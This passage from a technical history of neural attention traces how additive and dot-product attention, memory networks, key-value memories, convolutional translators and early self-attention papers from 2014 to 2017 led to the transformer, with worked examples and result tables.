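| 256 | 22.33 | 22.33 |
| 512 | 21.78 | 22.47 |
| 1,024 | 18.22 | 22.10 |

Additive scoring was at least as good as multiplicative scoring at every vector length, but at 128 and 256 the difference was 0.2 points or less. Multiplicative scoring requires less computation and did badly only with the longest vectors. The transformer applies the multiplicative formula, which was in print by March 2017, to its queries and keys, and adds one factor that shrinks the scores more for longer vectors.

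### Attention in the service of the LSTM

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a translator built for Google's public service, with eight LSTM layers in the encoder, eight in the decoder and additive attention between them. Plain stacks of LSTM layers had worked well up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. The team therefore used residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that gradients pass back through the stack more easily during training.

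The need to run the recurrent layers in parallel determined which decoder layer supplied the attention query. Each decoder layer ran on its own graphics processor, so an upper layer could work on one word while a lower layer started on the next. Wu and colleagues took the query from the bottom decoder layer and sent the resulting context vector to all the layers above. If the query had come from the top layer, the bottom layer would have had to wait for the whole stack to finish each word, and the extra processors would have been useless. For a similar reason, only the lowest encoder layer read the sentence in both directions.

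The team also used the attention weights to choose between candidate translations. The system added up the attention that each source word had received and penalised candidates for which some words had received little. This addressed a known fault of neural translators, which sometimes left out part of a sentence. Together with a correction for length, the penalty raised the score on the team's development data from 30.3 to 31.4.

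A single model scored 38.95 from English to French, ten points more than Bahdanau's best network on the same test. Both used attention, so the improvement came from other changes, including a deeper network and a vocabulary of word fragments that largely eliminated unknown words. It also took far more computing, with training lasting about six days on 96 graphics processors, more than 50 times as many processor-days as Bahdanau's longest run.

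Google reported that the system made about 60 per cent fewer errors than its phrase-based predecessor. This figure measures how much of the gap in ratings between the old system and human translators the new system closed. Bilingual raters scored 500 sentences for each language pair on a scale from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.885, the new one 5.428 and human translators 5.504, so the new system closed 87 per cent of the gap. From English to Chinese it closed 58 per cent, the lowest of the six results. The test used isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, but the improvement was large in every language pair.

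Early in 2017, Britz and colleagues found evidence that attention still needed a good recurrent network. They had expected a decoder with attention to have little need for gates, since it could look up whatever it needed at each step. But when they replaced the decoder's gated units with plain recurrent ones, the translation score fell from 21.78 to 15.38. They inferred that the decoder still carried information in its own state over many steps, though they also allowed that it might need gates to screen out irrelevant input.

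The test only replaced a good recurrent decoder with a worse one, and it gave the worse decoder no other way to consult the words it had already written, such as the self-attention in a transformer. The result therefore did not show that translation needed recurrence, though a reader could easily have taken it that way three months before the transformer appeared without it. The whole study used more than 250,000 hours of processor time, about 370 times as much as training the largest transformer took, though on older processors. Nearly all of its several hundred runs changed one setting at a time, and every design kept a recurrent encoder and decoder. An automated researcher limited to the same choices could have tuned the recurrent translator very thoroughly without ever trying a transformer.

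## Networks with a readable memory, 2014 to 2016

In translation, attention let one recurrent network read the states of another. The two groups that published within weeks of Bahdanau in 2014 instead gave their networks a separate memory. One of these designs led to a 2015 model that predicted text by reading its memory several times, without using a recurrent network to process the words.

### A memory the network can write to

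The Neural Turing Machine, which Graves and colleagues built at DeepMind, takes its name from Alan Turing's model of a computer with an endless tape. A neural network called the controller receives the input and produces the output. At every step, it also reads from and writes to a memory, which is a table of numbers with 128 rows of 20 numbers each in the experiments.

To read, the system gives each row a weight and returns the weighted average of the rows. It can set the weights by content, comparing a vector from the controller with every row by cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It multiplies the similarities by a strength that the controller also outputs, then applies a softmax to get the weights. Graves and colleagues call the controller's vector a key, but today it would be called a query.

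The system can also set the weights by location. It shifts the previous step's weights along the table, which lets it go through the rows in order. An imprecise shift spreads the weight over neighbouring rows. For example, it might turn a weight of 1 on a single row into weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on three neighbouring rows. The system corrects this by raising each weight to a power and rescaling. Squaring these weights gives about 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015 after rescaling.

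Writing uses weights of the same kind. For row M(i) with weight w(i), the update is

M(i) ← M(i) (1 − w(i) e) + w(i) a

where e is an erase vector of numbers between 0 and 1, and a is the vector to add. With a weight of 1 and an erase vector of ones, a replaces the old row. With a weight of 0, the row stays as it was. Every step is smooth, so gradient descent can train the controller to use the memory without anyone telling it where to store things.

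In the copying test, the network saw a random sequence of eight-bit vectors and had to reproduce it. This is hard for a standard recurrent network because it has to memorise the entire signal, as Fleuret explains in *Attention for Memory and Sequence Translation*. Graves and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of up to 20 vectors. An LSTM copied those almost perfectly but failed on longer ones. The Neural Turing Machine copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. In a sequence of 120, it repeated one vector, which pushed all the later ones back by one place. The machine had learned to write each vector to the next row of its memory, return to the start and read the rows in order.

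The controller could be an ordinary network without recurrence. On a test of recalling the item that follows a given one, this kind of controller learned faster than an LSTM controller. On a sorting test, it worked best with eight "heads", or sets of reading and writing weights, operating in parallel. Graves and colleagues suggested that sorting is difficult with one head because the controller can then transform only one stored vector per step. The transformer also runs several attention operations in parallel.

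"Neural Turing Machines" (2014) also notes that reading by content is more general than reading by location, since a row can include its own location as part of its content. The transformer relies on this when it adds a position vector to each word's vector. In the 2014 experiments, however, some kinds of generalisation, including copying long sequences, needed a separate mechanism for location.

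The Neural Turing Machine was no easier to run in parallel than an LSTM. Each read depended on earlier writes, so it still had to process a sequence in order.

### Memory Networks and labelled facts

Weston and colleagues at Facebook used a simpler memory for answering questions. Their system stores each sentence of a story in the next free slot and leaves it there. One story includes the sentences "Joe travelled to the office" and "Joe left the milk". When asked where the milk is, the system scores every stored sentence against the question and picks the best match, "Joe left the milk". It then scores the sentences against the question and the first match together, and picks "Joe travelled to the office". It produces the answer, "office", from the question and these two sentences.

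The system selects one sentence at each lookup, and gradient descent cannot learn from such an all-or-nothing choice. The training data therefore had to mark the supporting sentences for every question. Lecture slides from SLMath, a mathematics institute in California, describe this requirement as feasible only for simple tasks and a severe limit on the model's use.

With those labels, the method worked very well on stories from a small simulated world of four characters, three objects and five rooms. On the hardest version, it answered 99.9 per cent of questions correctly with two lookups and 44.4 per cent with one, while an LSTM answered 29.0 per cent correctly. The comparison with the LSTM favours the memory network, because the LSTM had no easy way to use the labels. Both versions of the memory network had the labels, so comparing one lookup with two is a fair test of repeated reading.

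### One hop, step by step

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, replaced the outright choice with a softmax. Weston was one of the four authors. The model turns the question into a vector u, and each stored sentence i into two vectors, mᵢ for matching and cᵢ for returning. One reading of the memory, which they call a hop, is

pᵢ = softmax(u · mᵢ)

o = Σ pᵢ cᵢ

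u′ = u + o

The first two lines are an ordinary attention step, with the question as the query. The third adds the result to the question, and the new vector u′ is the query for the next hop. After the last hop, the model multiplies the final vector by a table of weights and applies another softmax to choose the answer.

Suppose the memory holds "John took the milk there", "John moved to the hallway" and "Mary went back to the bedroom", and the question is "Where is the milk?" Let each vector have two numbers, the first concerned with milk and the second with John's movements:

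| Sentence | Matching vector m | Returned vector c | Weight in hop 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John took the milk there | (1, 0) | (−2, 4) | 0.91 |
| John moved to the hallway | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.045 |
| Mary went back to the bedroom | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.045 |

If u is (3, 0), the scores are 3, 0 and 0, and the softmax gives the weights in the last column. The weighted average o is (−1.77, 3.73), so u′ is (1.23, 3.73). The query, which was initially about milk, is now mostly about John. The second hop uses the same table of vectors, so the scores are 1.23, 3.73 and 0, and the sentence about the hallway gets a weight of 0.90.

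The example depends on having two vectors per sentence. If the model returned the matching vectors themselves, each hop could only make the query more like the vectors it had already matched. In the example, u′ would be (3.91, 0.05), and the second hop would put 0.96 of the weight on the first sentence again.

A trained model behaved in much the same way on a five-sentence version of this story. It gave "John took the milk there" a weight of 0.88 in the first hop and 1.00 in the second. In the third hop it gave all the weight to "John moved to the hallway", then answered correctly. It had been trained without labels marking the relevant sentences.

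### Vectors for order

The softmax takes no account of the order of the sentences, yet the order decides where the milk is. Weston and colleagues had considered adding features for a sentence's place in memory. They had more success with features that showed which of two sentences was older. Sukhbaatar and colleagues instead learned a vector for each place and added it to the sentence's vector:

mᵢ = A xᵢ + T_A(i)

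Here xᵢ stands for the words of sentence i, A is a table of word vectors, and T_A(i) is the learned vector for place i. The returned vector cᵢ has its own tables, C and T_C. Places are counted backwards from the question, so place 1 is always the most recent sentence. During training the team inserted empty entries at random, up to 10 per cent of the story, to keep the model from relying too heavily on exact places.

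Some transformers mark position by adding a learned vector. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used the name "position encoding" for a different method, a fixed formula that multiplies each word's vector by numbers that depend on the word's place in its sentence. Without this formula, the model treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The formula lowered the average error on the question-answering tasks from 25.1 to 20.3 per cent.

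### Results on questions and text

Those tasks came from *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), by Weston and six colleagues. There are 20 of them, each testing a skill such as counting, deduction or combining two facts, in a language of only 177 words. With 1,000 training questions per task, the average errors were:

| Model | Labelled facts in training | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
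| LSTM | No | 51.3 |
| Original memory network, trained with a rule of thumb | No | 40.2 |
| End-to-end, one hop | No | 25.8 |
| End-to-end, two hops | No | 15.6 |
| End-to-end, three hops | No | 13.3 |
| End-to-end, three hops, random empty entries | No | 12.4 |
| Original memory network | Yes | 6.7 |

Most of the benefit of repeated reading came from the second hop. On questions that required two supporting facts, the error dropped from 62.0 per cent with one hop to 15.6 with two. Labels still helped, and some tasks were too hard for every version. The best end-to-end model got more than 80 per cent of the answers wrong when it had to find a path between two places. On some tasks, the results also varied greatly between training runs, so the team trained each model ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error.

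The team made training more reliable by removing the softmax from the hops at first and putting it back once progress stopped. On a simple induction task, this cut the error from 52.1 to 1.6 per cent. The team attributed the improvement to the simpler model being less likely to get stuck in a poor solution early on. Without the softmax, a hop is the same operation as reading a fast weight memory.

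For language modelling, Sukhbaatar and colleagues stored up to 200 of the preceding words, one per memory entry, each with a vector for its position. The task has no question, so the first query was a fixed vector with every element set to 0.1. The model then made up to seven hops and predicted the next word. It was recurrent in that it used the same weights at each hop, but it carried nothing from one word to the next except the stored words. During training, it could therefore make predictions for different places in a text in parallel, though the team did not present this as an advantage.

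The usual measure for language models is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of about a million words, the memory network reached 111 and a tuned LSTM 115. On Text8, a larger sample from Wikipedia, the memory network reached 147 and the LSTM 154. Increasing the number of hops from two to seven improved the memory network's Text8 score from 187 to 147. Some hops focused on the last few words, while others spread their weight over the whole memory.

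The advantage over the LSTM was small, with a perplexity of 111 against 115, or an average loss of 4.71 against 4.74. The team had also tried more than a dozen combinations of hops and memory size, and they acknowledged that much larger LSTMs had the best published results. Even so, by March 2015 a model that relied on attention to relate words had matched a tuned recurrent network at predicting text.

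### The missing step

The 2015 model already had several parts that people associate with the transformer. It used different learned tables to turn each stored item into two vectors, one for matching against the query and one for returning. It stacked several readings of the memory and added each result to the query vector for that reading, as a residual connection does. It also added vectors to mark order.

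However, only the query changes from hop to hop. Each memory entry depends only on its own words and its position. The vector for "John took the milk there" is the same whether the previous sentence put John in the kitchen or the garden, so it cannot record where "there" is. The model has to collect that information in the query, which is a single vector. In a language model, the entry for "bank" is likewise the same whether or not "river" is also in the memory. Self-attention in a transformer instead uses every word as a query and updates all the vectors at each layer.

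In 2014, Weston and colleagues described a general memory network with a component, G, that updates every memory entry, given the new input and all the other entries. They suggested that more sophisticated versions of G could revise old memories based on new evidence, but the one they built only filled empty slots. Using the 2015 reading operation as G, with each entry as a query, would have given something close to a layer of self-attention.

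Using every stored sentence as a query is a small change to the design, and a program that tried existing operations in every open place might have found it. But it would have required much more computation. With 50 stored sentences, a hop with one query requires 50 comparisons, while a hop in which every sentence is a query requires 2,500. Sukhbaatar and colleagues already worried that soft lookups would not scale to larger memories. The tasks also gave little reason to do the extra computation, since each had one question and needed one answer. The benefit of updating all the entries would have been easier to see in translation, where a system has to produce a useful vector for every source word.

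### Keys and values as separate things

*Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) introduced the terms "key" and "value" into this family of models. Each memory entry pairs a key, which the model matches against the question, with a value, which it returns. A fact about a film might have the key "Blade Runner, directed by" and the value "Ridley Scott". For ordinary text, the key can be a window of seven words and the value the name at its center, since the surrounding words are likely to resemble the question and the name is likely to be the answer.

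The team tested this on about 100,000 questions about films, with three sources of knowledge. The figures are the percentage of questions for which the model's first answer was right:

| Source | Plain memory network | Key-value memory network |
|---|---|---|
| Database made by people | 78.5 | 93.9 |
| Database extracted from Wikipedia by software | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| Wikipedia text | 69.9 | 76.2 |

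The plain network received the same information with each key and value joined together, so the gains come from keeping them separate. The improvement was largest for the human-made database, where it is clearest which part of a fact belongs in the question and which in the answer.

The 2015 model turned the same text into two different vectors, one serving as the key and the other as the value. Miller and colleagues describe it as the special case in which key and value are the same, which is true of the text but not of the vectors. In the 2016 model, people choose different text for the key and the value, and a single learned table turns both into vectors. A transformer computes its keys and values from the same vector with two learned tables, so its arrangement is closer to the 2015 model's, although it takes the terms "key" and "value" from the 2016 model.

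In *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling*, Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) applied the key-value split to an LSTM language model that attends to its own earlier outputs. They argued that each output vector was used for too many purposes, since it had to predict the next word, act as a key for matching and carry content for later predictions. They therefore divided the vector into three equal parts, one for each purpose. The current word's key also served as the query.

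On 7,500 Wikipedia articles, the plain LSTM had a perplexity of 85.2. Ordinary attention lowered it to 82.0, separate keys and values to 78.2, and the three-way split to 75.8. All four models had about the same number of weights. Most of the weights in such a model turn its output into scores for 77,000 words, and the three-way split used only a third of the output for that. This made room for an LSTM with 834 units instead of 300, which may explain part of the gain.

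Attention itself contributed very little. The model with the three-way split could attend to up to 15 previous words, but it mostly used the last five. When the team restricted attention to the previous output, leaving the softmax only one item to weight, the perplexity was still 76.1. A model with no attention at all, which joined parts of its latest outputs, reached 75.9. Daniluk and colleagues concluded that training language models to use distant words was notoriously hard.

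Their LSTM already carried a summary of the recent text, so looking back over 15 words added little. The 2015 memory network had no such summary and relied entirely on its stored words, so the extra hops made a large difference. Neither team compared the same attention mechanism with and without a recurrent network beneath it, which would have shown whether attention was weak at modelling language or the LSTM already did the same job.

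## Sequence models that run in parallel, 2015 to 2017

The 2015 memory network could train in parallel, but as a by-product of its design. Over the next two years, other researchers made parallel processing their main aim because recurrent networks used so little of their hardware's computing power.

### Why recurrent networks leave a processor idle

A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of small arithmetic units and is fast only when it has enough independent calculations to occupy them. A recurrent layer often provides too few because it has to finish each step before it starts the next. In *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs*, Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom (2016) measured the effect on an LSTM with 512 hidden units processing 64 sequences at once. A straightforward program ran at about 0.4 trillion operations per second, about 7 per cent of the chip's maximum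 of 5.8 trillion.

Fetching the weights from memory also takes time. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers, explains that today's hardware does arithmetic faster than it moves data. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights holds a million numbers, and multiplying it by one vector takes one multiplication for each weight the processor reads. According to Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, a chip can be 100 times faster at arithmetic than at moving data, so with one vector it spends about 99 per cent of the time reading weights. If it multiplies the same table by 100 vectors together, it does 100 times the arithmetic without reading any more weights.

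A recurrent network can get those extra vectors by processing many sentences side by side, but it must go through the weights again at every step. With 64 sentences of 50 words, it uses the weights 50 times, for 64 vectors each time, while a network that handles all positions together uses them once, for 3,200 vectors. Adding more sentences helps the recurrent network, but Shazeer points out that the intermediate results for those sentences fill the memory, which limits the size of the model and the length of the sequences. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, he attributes the rise of deep learning largely to matrix multiplication, which performs about N³ operations on only N² numbers.

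Better programming recovered much of the lost speed. Appleyard and colleagues made their LSTM 11 times faster by merging small multiplications and overlapping the work of successive layers. Google's translator also overlapped its layers. The chipmaker NVIDIA built these methods into its software library. The methods allowed more work to run in parallel across layers and gates, but each layer still had to process the sequence in order.

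A translation model without recurrence still has to write its output one word at a time, since each word depends on those before it. In training, however, the model already has the correct translation, so it can predict all the words at once. When Shazeer timed a transformer, the encoder, which reads all positions together, took 1.7 microseconds per word fragment, while the decoder, which writes one fragment at a time, took 46.

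### Counting the steps between two words

The more steps a layer must run in sequence, the less work the processor can do in parallel. Path length is the number of steps a signal must pass through to get from one position to another, and shorter paths make it easier for the network to learn connections between distant words. A recurrent layer reading 50 words takes 50 sequential steps, and a signal from the first word must pass through all 50 to reach the last.

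A convolution applies the same table of weights to every window of neighbouring vectors. No window depends on the result of another, so the processor can compute all 50 windows of a 50-word sentence in a single step. If each window contains the current word and the two before it, the last word's new vector reflects three words after one layer, five after two and seven after three. Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2016), in *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation*, give the number of layers needed to span n words as (n − 1)/(k − 1), rounded up, where k is the width of the window. For 50 words and a window of three, this is 49/2, which rounds up to 25 layers.

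A dilated convolution leaves gaps between the words in its window. With a dilation of 4, a window of three contains the current word, the word four places back and the word eight places back. If the dilation doubles at each layer, from 1 to 16, the five layers cover 3, 7, 15, 31 and then 63 words.

| Design | Sequential steps per layer | Layers needed for 50 words | Path from first word to last |
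|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Convolution, window of 3 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Convolution, window of 5 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Dilated convolution, window of 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

For 100 words, the path grows to 100 steps in the recurrent network and 50 in the plain convolution with a window of three, but only 6 with doubling dilation. Self-attention needs one step at any length. If each step multiplied the training signal by 0.9, about 0.5 per cent of it would remain after 50 steps, 7 per cent after 25 and 59 per cent after 5. LSTM cells and residual connections reduce such losses but do not shorten the path.

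### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, wanted a network that could learn procedures such as long multiplication. Kaiser later became one of the transformer's eight designers. He and Sutskever argued that the Neural Turing Machine was slow and hard to train because it worked sequentially. Their Neural GPU starts by writing the whole input into its memory, a grid of vectors four wide and as long as the input. At each step, a convolution recomputes every vector from the three-by-three block around it, while gates control how much of the old vector remains. The network repeats this step once for every symbol in the input, then reads the answer from one edge of the grid.

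A longer input therefore still requires more sequential steps. But each step works on all positions, so total computation can grow with the square of the input length. That suits long multiplication, in which every digit of one number must be multiplied by every digit of the other.

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, and the best versions then added and multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without an error. An LSTM with attention got no 100-bit additions right and could not learn multiplication even at 20 bits. But they trained 729 versions of the Neural GPU for each result, and usually only a few worked at 2,000 bits. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) reports that such models need a curriculum, in which short examples come before long ones. Kaiser and Sutskever did not test translation, but they suggested language as a next step.

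### Active memory against attention

A year later, *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?* (Kaiser and Samy Bengio, 2016) tested the Neural GPU's approach on translation. The paper used "active memory" for any design that, like the Neural GPU, changes every part of its memory at every step. In a translation model with attention, by contrast, the stored vectors stay fixed while the decoder reads them.

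"Can Active Memory Replace Attention?" (Kaiser and Bengio, 2016) argued that the softmax pushes attention towards a single item, which makes tasks that need two items at once harder. To add 1250 and 2315, for example, a network has to attend to one digit from each number at the same time. This would be difficult with only one attention operation, but two operations side by side could do it.

On English-to-French translation, however, the original Neural GPU failed completely:

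| Model | Perplexity per word | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Neural GPU | 30.1 | below 5 |
| Neural GPU that sees the previous output word | 11.8 | below 5 |
| Extended Neural GPU, which sees all previous output words | 3.3 | 29.6 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 3.4 | 26.4 |

Kaiser and Bengio traced the failure to the Neural GPU predicting each output word independently of the others. That works for arithmetic, which has one right answer, but a sentence has many good translations. "Thank you very much" can become "merci beaucoup" or "je vous remercie", and a network that predicts the words independently may combine the start of one with the end of the other. The extended version records each word it produces on an output tape, and every later update of the memory uses the tape.

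The extended version also translated long sentences better than the attention model did. Its lead of 3.2 BLEU probably overstates the difference, since the two models predicted words almost equally well and searched for complete translations in different ways. It was slower, taking about 1.7 seconds per training step to the attention model's 1.2. Its decoder updated the whole memory once for each output word, starting from the result of the previous update, so Kaiser and Bengio had replaced attention but kept recurrence.

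Kaiser and Bengio concluded that active memory might replace soft attention, but they also considered the two compatible and looked forward to combining them. Self-attention is such a combination. It updates every vector in a sequence at once, as active memory does, but uses attention instead of a convolution. Kaiser went on to co-author the transformer paper, which appeared eight months later.

### Reducing recurrence to a minimum

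The slow part of an LSTM step is multiplying the previous hidden state by tables of weights, which cannot begin until the previous step ends. Bradbury, Merity and colleagues (2016), in *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed that multiplication. Their network computes its gates and its new content with convolutions over neighbouring inputs, at all positions together. Only one simple operation still runs in order:

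cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) zₜ

Here cₜ is the memory, zₜ is the new content and fₜ is the forget gate, and the multiplication is entry by entry. If a memory entry is 4, the new content is 0 and the gate is 0.75, the entry becomes 3. The step uses no learned weights of its own, so it takes very little time, even over a long sequence.

Bradbury and colleagues tested the network by translating TED talks from German to English. The network processed text one character at a time and used attention in its decoder. It scored 19.41 BLEU, compared with 16.53 for an LSTM of the same size, and a pass through the training data took 1.0 hours instead of 4.2. Word-based systems from other groups had already scored higher, at 20.2 and 24.0.

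The speed advantage varied with the workload, much as the hardware argument predicts. With 8 sequences of 512 items processed at once, one layer ran about 17 times as fast as an LSTM layer. With 256 sequences it ran only 1.3 times as fast, because the LSTM could then keep the processor busy too. Parallel designs therefore gain most on long sequences, when only a few fit in memory at a time.

### ByteNet

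Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues had removed recurrence entirely a month earlier, in *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (2016). Their translator, ByteNet, also works on characters. Its encoder and decoder each have 30 blocks of dilated convolutions with windows of three positions. The dilation goes from 1 to 16 over five blocks, then starts again. Every block has a residual connection.

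ByteNet has no attention either. Its decoder sits directly on top of the encoder, so when it generates character 40 of the translation, it reads the encoder's vector 40 along with what came before. German sentences tend to be longer than English ones, so the encoder produces 1.2 vectors for every English character. The convolutions have to handle any change in word order.

ByteNet scored 23.75 BLEU on English-to-German translation. Google's LSTM system scored 22.62 with characters and 24.61 with word fragments. Kalchbrenner and colleagues did not report a training time, so ByteNet's practical speed is unclear.

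"Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time" (October 2016) set out what a translation network should achieve. Its running time should grow only in proportion to sentence length, and it should be able to process all positions in parallel. Its representation of the source should grow with the source, and signals should travel along short paths. Vaswani and colleagues later justified self-attention by very similar criteria: computation per layer, sequential steps and path length.

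Kalchbrenner and colleagues' comparison of path lengths in nine designs gave a strong hint about the solution. In a recurrent translator with attention, a source word could reach any word of the translation in one step, which was shorter than any path in ByteNet. They objected to the number of comparisons attention required, which had also worried Bahdanau's team. This number matters more for characters than for words, because two sentences of 50 words need 2,500 comparisons, while two of 300 characters need 90,000.

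### The convolutional translator

Gehring and colleagues at Facebook removed recurrence in two stages. In November 2016 they replaced only the encoder, keeping an LSTM decoder with attention. On a small German-to-English test, their deep convolutional encoder scored 30.4 BLEU, compared with 29.7 for a bidirectional LSTM encoder. They added a learned position vector to each word's vector, citing the 2015 memory network as a precedent. Without these position vectors, the convolutional encoder's score fell to 25.2, while the LSTM encoder, which processes words in order, scored 29.8.

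Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, replaced the decoder as well. They published in May, a month before the transformer paper. In both halves of the network, each layer computes

hᵢ′ = A σ(B) + hᵢ

where A and B are two convolutions over the window around position i, and σ turns B into gates between 0 and 1. The added input, hᵢ, is a residual connection. The decoder's windows cover only earlier words, so in training it cannot look ahead at the answer.

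Every decoder layer has its own attention step after the convolution. The query combines the decoder's vector with that of the word just written, and the network scores it by dot product against the encoder's final vectors, which serve as the keys. Each value is the key plus the source word's original vector, which supplies exact information about that word. The network adds the weighted sum of the values to the decoder's vector, and the next layer uses the result in its own attention step. Gehring and colleagues compared the repeated attention to the hops of the 2015 memory network, and the separate keys and values to those of the 2016 one.

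| | Google's LSTM system | Convolutional translator |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, BLEU | 24.61 | 25.16 |
| English to French, BLEU | 38.95 | 40.51 |
| Training for French | 96 processors for 6 days | 8 processors for about 37 days |

The French model took about half as many processor-days to train as Google's. A smaller version scored 39.41 after two weeks on eight processors, less than a fifth of the processor-days Google used. The German model trained for 18.5 days on a single processor. Translation was also 9 to 21 times faster, depending on the graphics card.

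In a further test, a smaller model scored 21.63 with attention in all five decoder layers, compared with 21.31 with attention in only the best single layer. The additional attention slowed training by only 4 per cent, which weakened the objection that attention required too much computation. Removing the position vectors lowered this model's score by just 0.5, apparently because its many layers could learn relative order from the windows.

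Shazeer and others had built an LSTM system that scored higher than the convolutional translator, with 26.03 in German and 40.56 in French. It sends each input to a few of many specialised subnetworks. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that it took about twice as much computation as the convolutional model in German but slightly less in French. Still, the convolutional results showed, before the transformer, that a translator without recurrence could be about as good as the best LSTMs.

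The network still needed several layers to connect distant words in the same sentence. With windows of three, two source words ten places apart first contribute to the same vector in the fifth layer. The French decoder could use only the last 25 words of its own translation, but it could reach any source word in one step through attention.

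## Attention within a single text, 2016 to early 2017

Self-attention connects distant words in the same text in one step, without the stack of layers that the convolutional translator needed. Vaswani and colleagues cite four papers that had already used it, the first from January 2016.

### An LSTM that looks back

Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, doubted that an LSTM's latest state could always hold everything the network needed from a long sentence. Their network, the LSTMN, keeps the hidden state h and the memory cell c of every word it has read. At word t, it compares each earlier word i with the current one and takes weighted averages:

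aᵢ = v · tanh(W hᵢ + U xₜ + V h̃ₜ₋₁)

sᵢ = softmax(aᵢ)

h̃ₜ = Σ sᵢ hᵢ and c̃ₜ = Σ sᵢ cᵢ

This is additive attention, with the current word xₜ and the previous average h̃ₜ₋₁ together as the query. The two averages then replace the previous state and cell in the usual LSTM equations. When an ordinary LSTM reaches "run" in "The FBI is chasing a criminal on the run", it starts from the state left by "the", while the LSTMN can start from an average weighted mostly toward the state for "criminal".

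Each stored vector in the LSTMN reflects the words before it, unlike the entries of the 2015 memory network. Later words cannot change it, so if "river" comes after "bank", the vector for "bank" stays the same. Cheng and colleagues pointed out that a network could also revise old entries, for instance when the end of a sentence shows that the beginning meant something else, but they did not build such a network.

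The LSTMN is no easier to run in parallel than an LSTM, because each word's state depends on the finished states of the words before it. For a 50-word sentence, it takes 50 sequential steps, as an LSTM does, and also makes 1,225 comparisons between words.

On Penn Treebank, the LSTMN reached a perplexity of 108, compared with 115 for an LSTM with the same number of hidden units. Cheng and colleagues also stacked the layers, using a lower layer's output as the query for the layer above. Three layers lowered the perplexity to 102, while three ordinary LSTM layers stayed at 115 and the best of the more elaborate LSTMs reached 107. Much of the attention went to recent words, as Daniluk and colleagues also found a year later.

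Cheng and colleagues described an encoder and a decoder, both LSTMNs, with attention within the encoder, within the decoder, and from the decoder to the source. The transformer uses attention in the same three places. Cheng and colleagues mentioned translation as a task involving two sequences, but they tested this design only on classifying pairs of sentences.

### Attend, compare, aggregate

The classification task was natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and determines whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) collection has about 570,000 such pairs.

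Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, argued that a system could often tell whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another by matching small pieces of the two. Their example is a long sentence about Bob, who cannot sleep because of the thunder and lightning outside. "Bob is awake" follows because "awake" matches "cannot sleep", and "It is sunny outside" contradicts the sentence because "sunny" conflicts with "thunder and lightning". Neither conclusion requires a vector for the whole sentence. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the four authors, later proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, an idea that led to the transformer.

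Their model has no recurrence or convolution. It starts from ordinary word vectors, aᵢ for the first sentence and bⱼ for the second, and works in three steps.

In the attend step, a small network F transforms every word, and the dot products of the results give the match scores:

eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ)

A softmax over j then gives each word aᵢ a weighted average, βᵢ, of the second sentence's words. The same operation in the other direction gives each bⱼ a weighted average of the first sentence's words. If "awake" scores 0 with "Bob" and 3 with both "cannot" and "sleep", the weights are 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49, so the model pairs "awake" almost entirely with an equal mixture of "cannot" and "sleep".

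In the compare step, a second network, G, turns each word and its average into a comparison vector, G(aᵢ, βᵢ). In the aggregate step, the model adds up the comparison vectors for each sentence, and a third network, H, uses the two sums to choose among the three answers.

Using a dot product reduces the computation in the first step. For two sentences of 20 words each, the model runs F 40 times, whereas a network that scored each pair of words separately would run 400 times. With vectors of 200 numbers, the dot products add only 80,000 multiplications, while passing one sentence through a single table of 200 by 200 weights takes 800,000. Parikh and colleagues concluded that when sentences have fewer words than the vectors have numbers, their model needs about as much computation as an LSTM and can process all the words in parallel, but they gave no timings. Vaswani and colleagues later compared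 sentence length with vector length in the same way to argue for self-attention.

An optional step before these three applies attention inside each sentence:

fᵢⱼ = F′(aᵢ) · F′(aⱼ) + d(i − j)

aᵢ′ = Σⱼ softmax(fᵢⱼ) aⱼ

F′ is another small network, and d is a learned number that depends on the distance between the two words, with a single value for all distances over ten. The model joins aᵢ′ to the original vector aᵢ and uses the result in the attend step. Every word is a query, and the model computes all the new vectors in parallel. Self-attention without recurrence was therefore in print by June 2016, a year before the transformer.

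Parikh and colleagues' intra-sentence attention was simpler than the transformer's self-attention. The same network produced both queries and keys, so apart from the distance term, "judge" matched "paid" as well as "paid" matched "judge". The transformer uses separate weight matrices for queries and keys, so the two scores can differ. Parikh and colleagues also applied intra-sentence attention only once, to the original word vectors.

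The results on SNLI's 9,824 test pairs were:

| Model | Weights, excluding word vectors | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs that read each sentence separately | 3.0 million | 80.6 |
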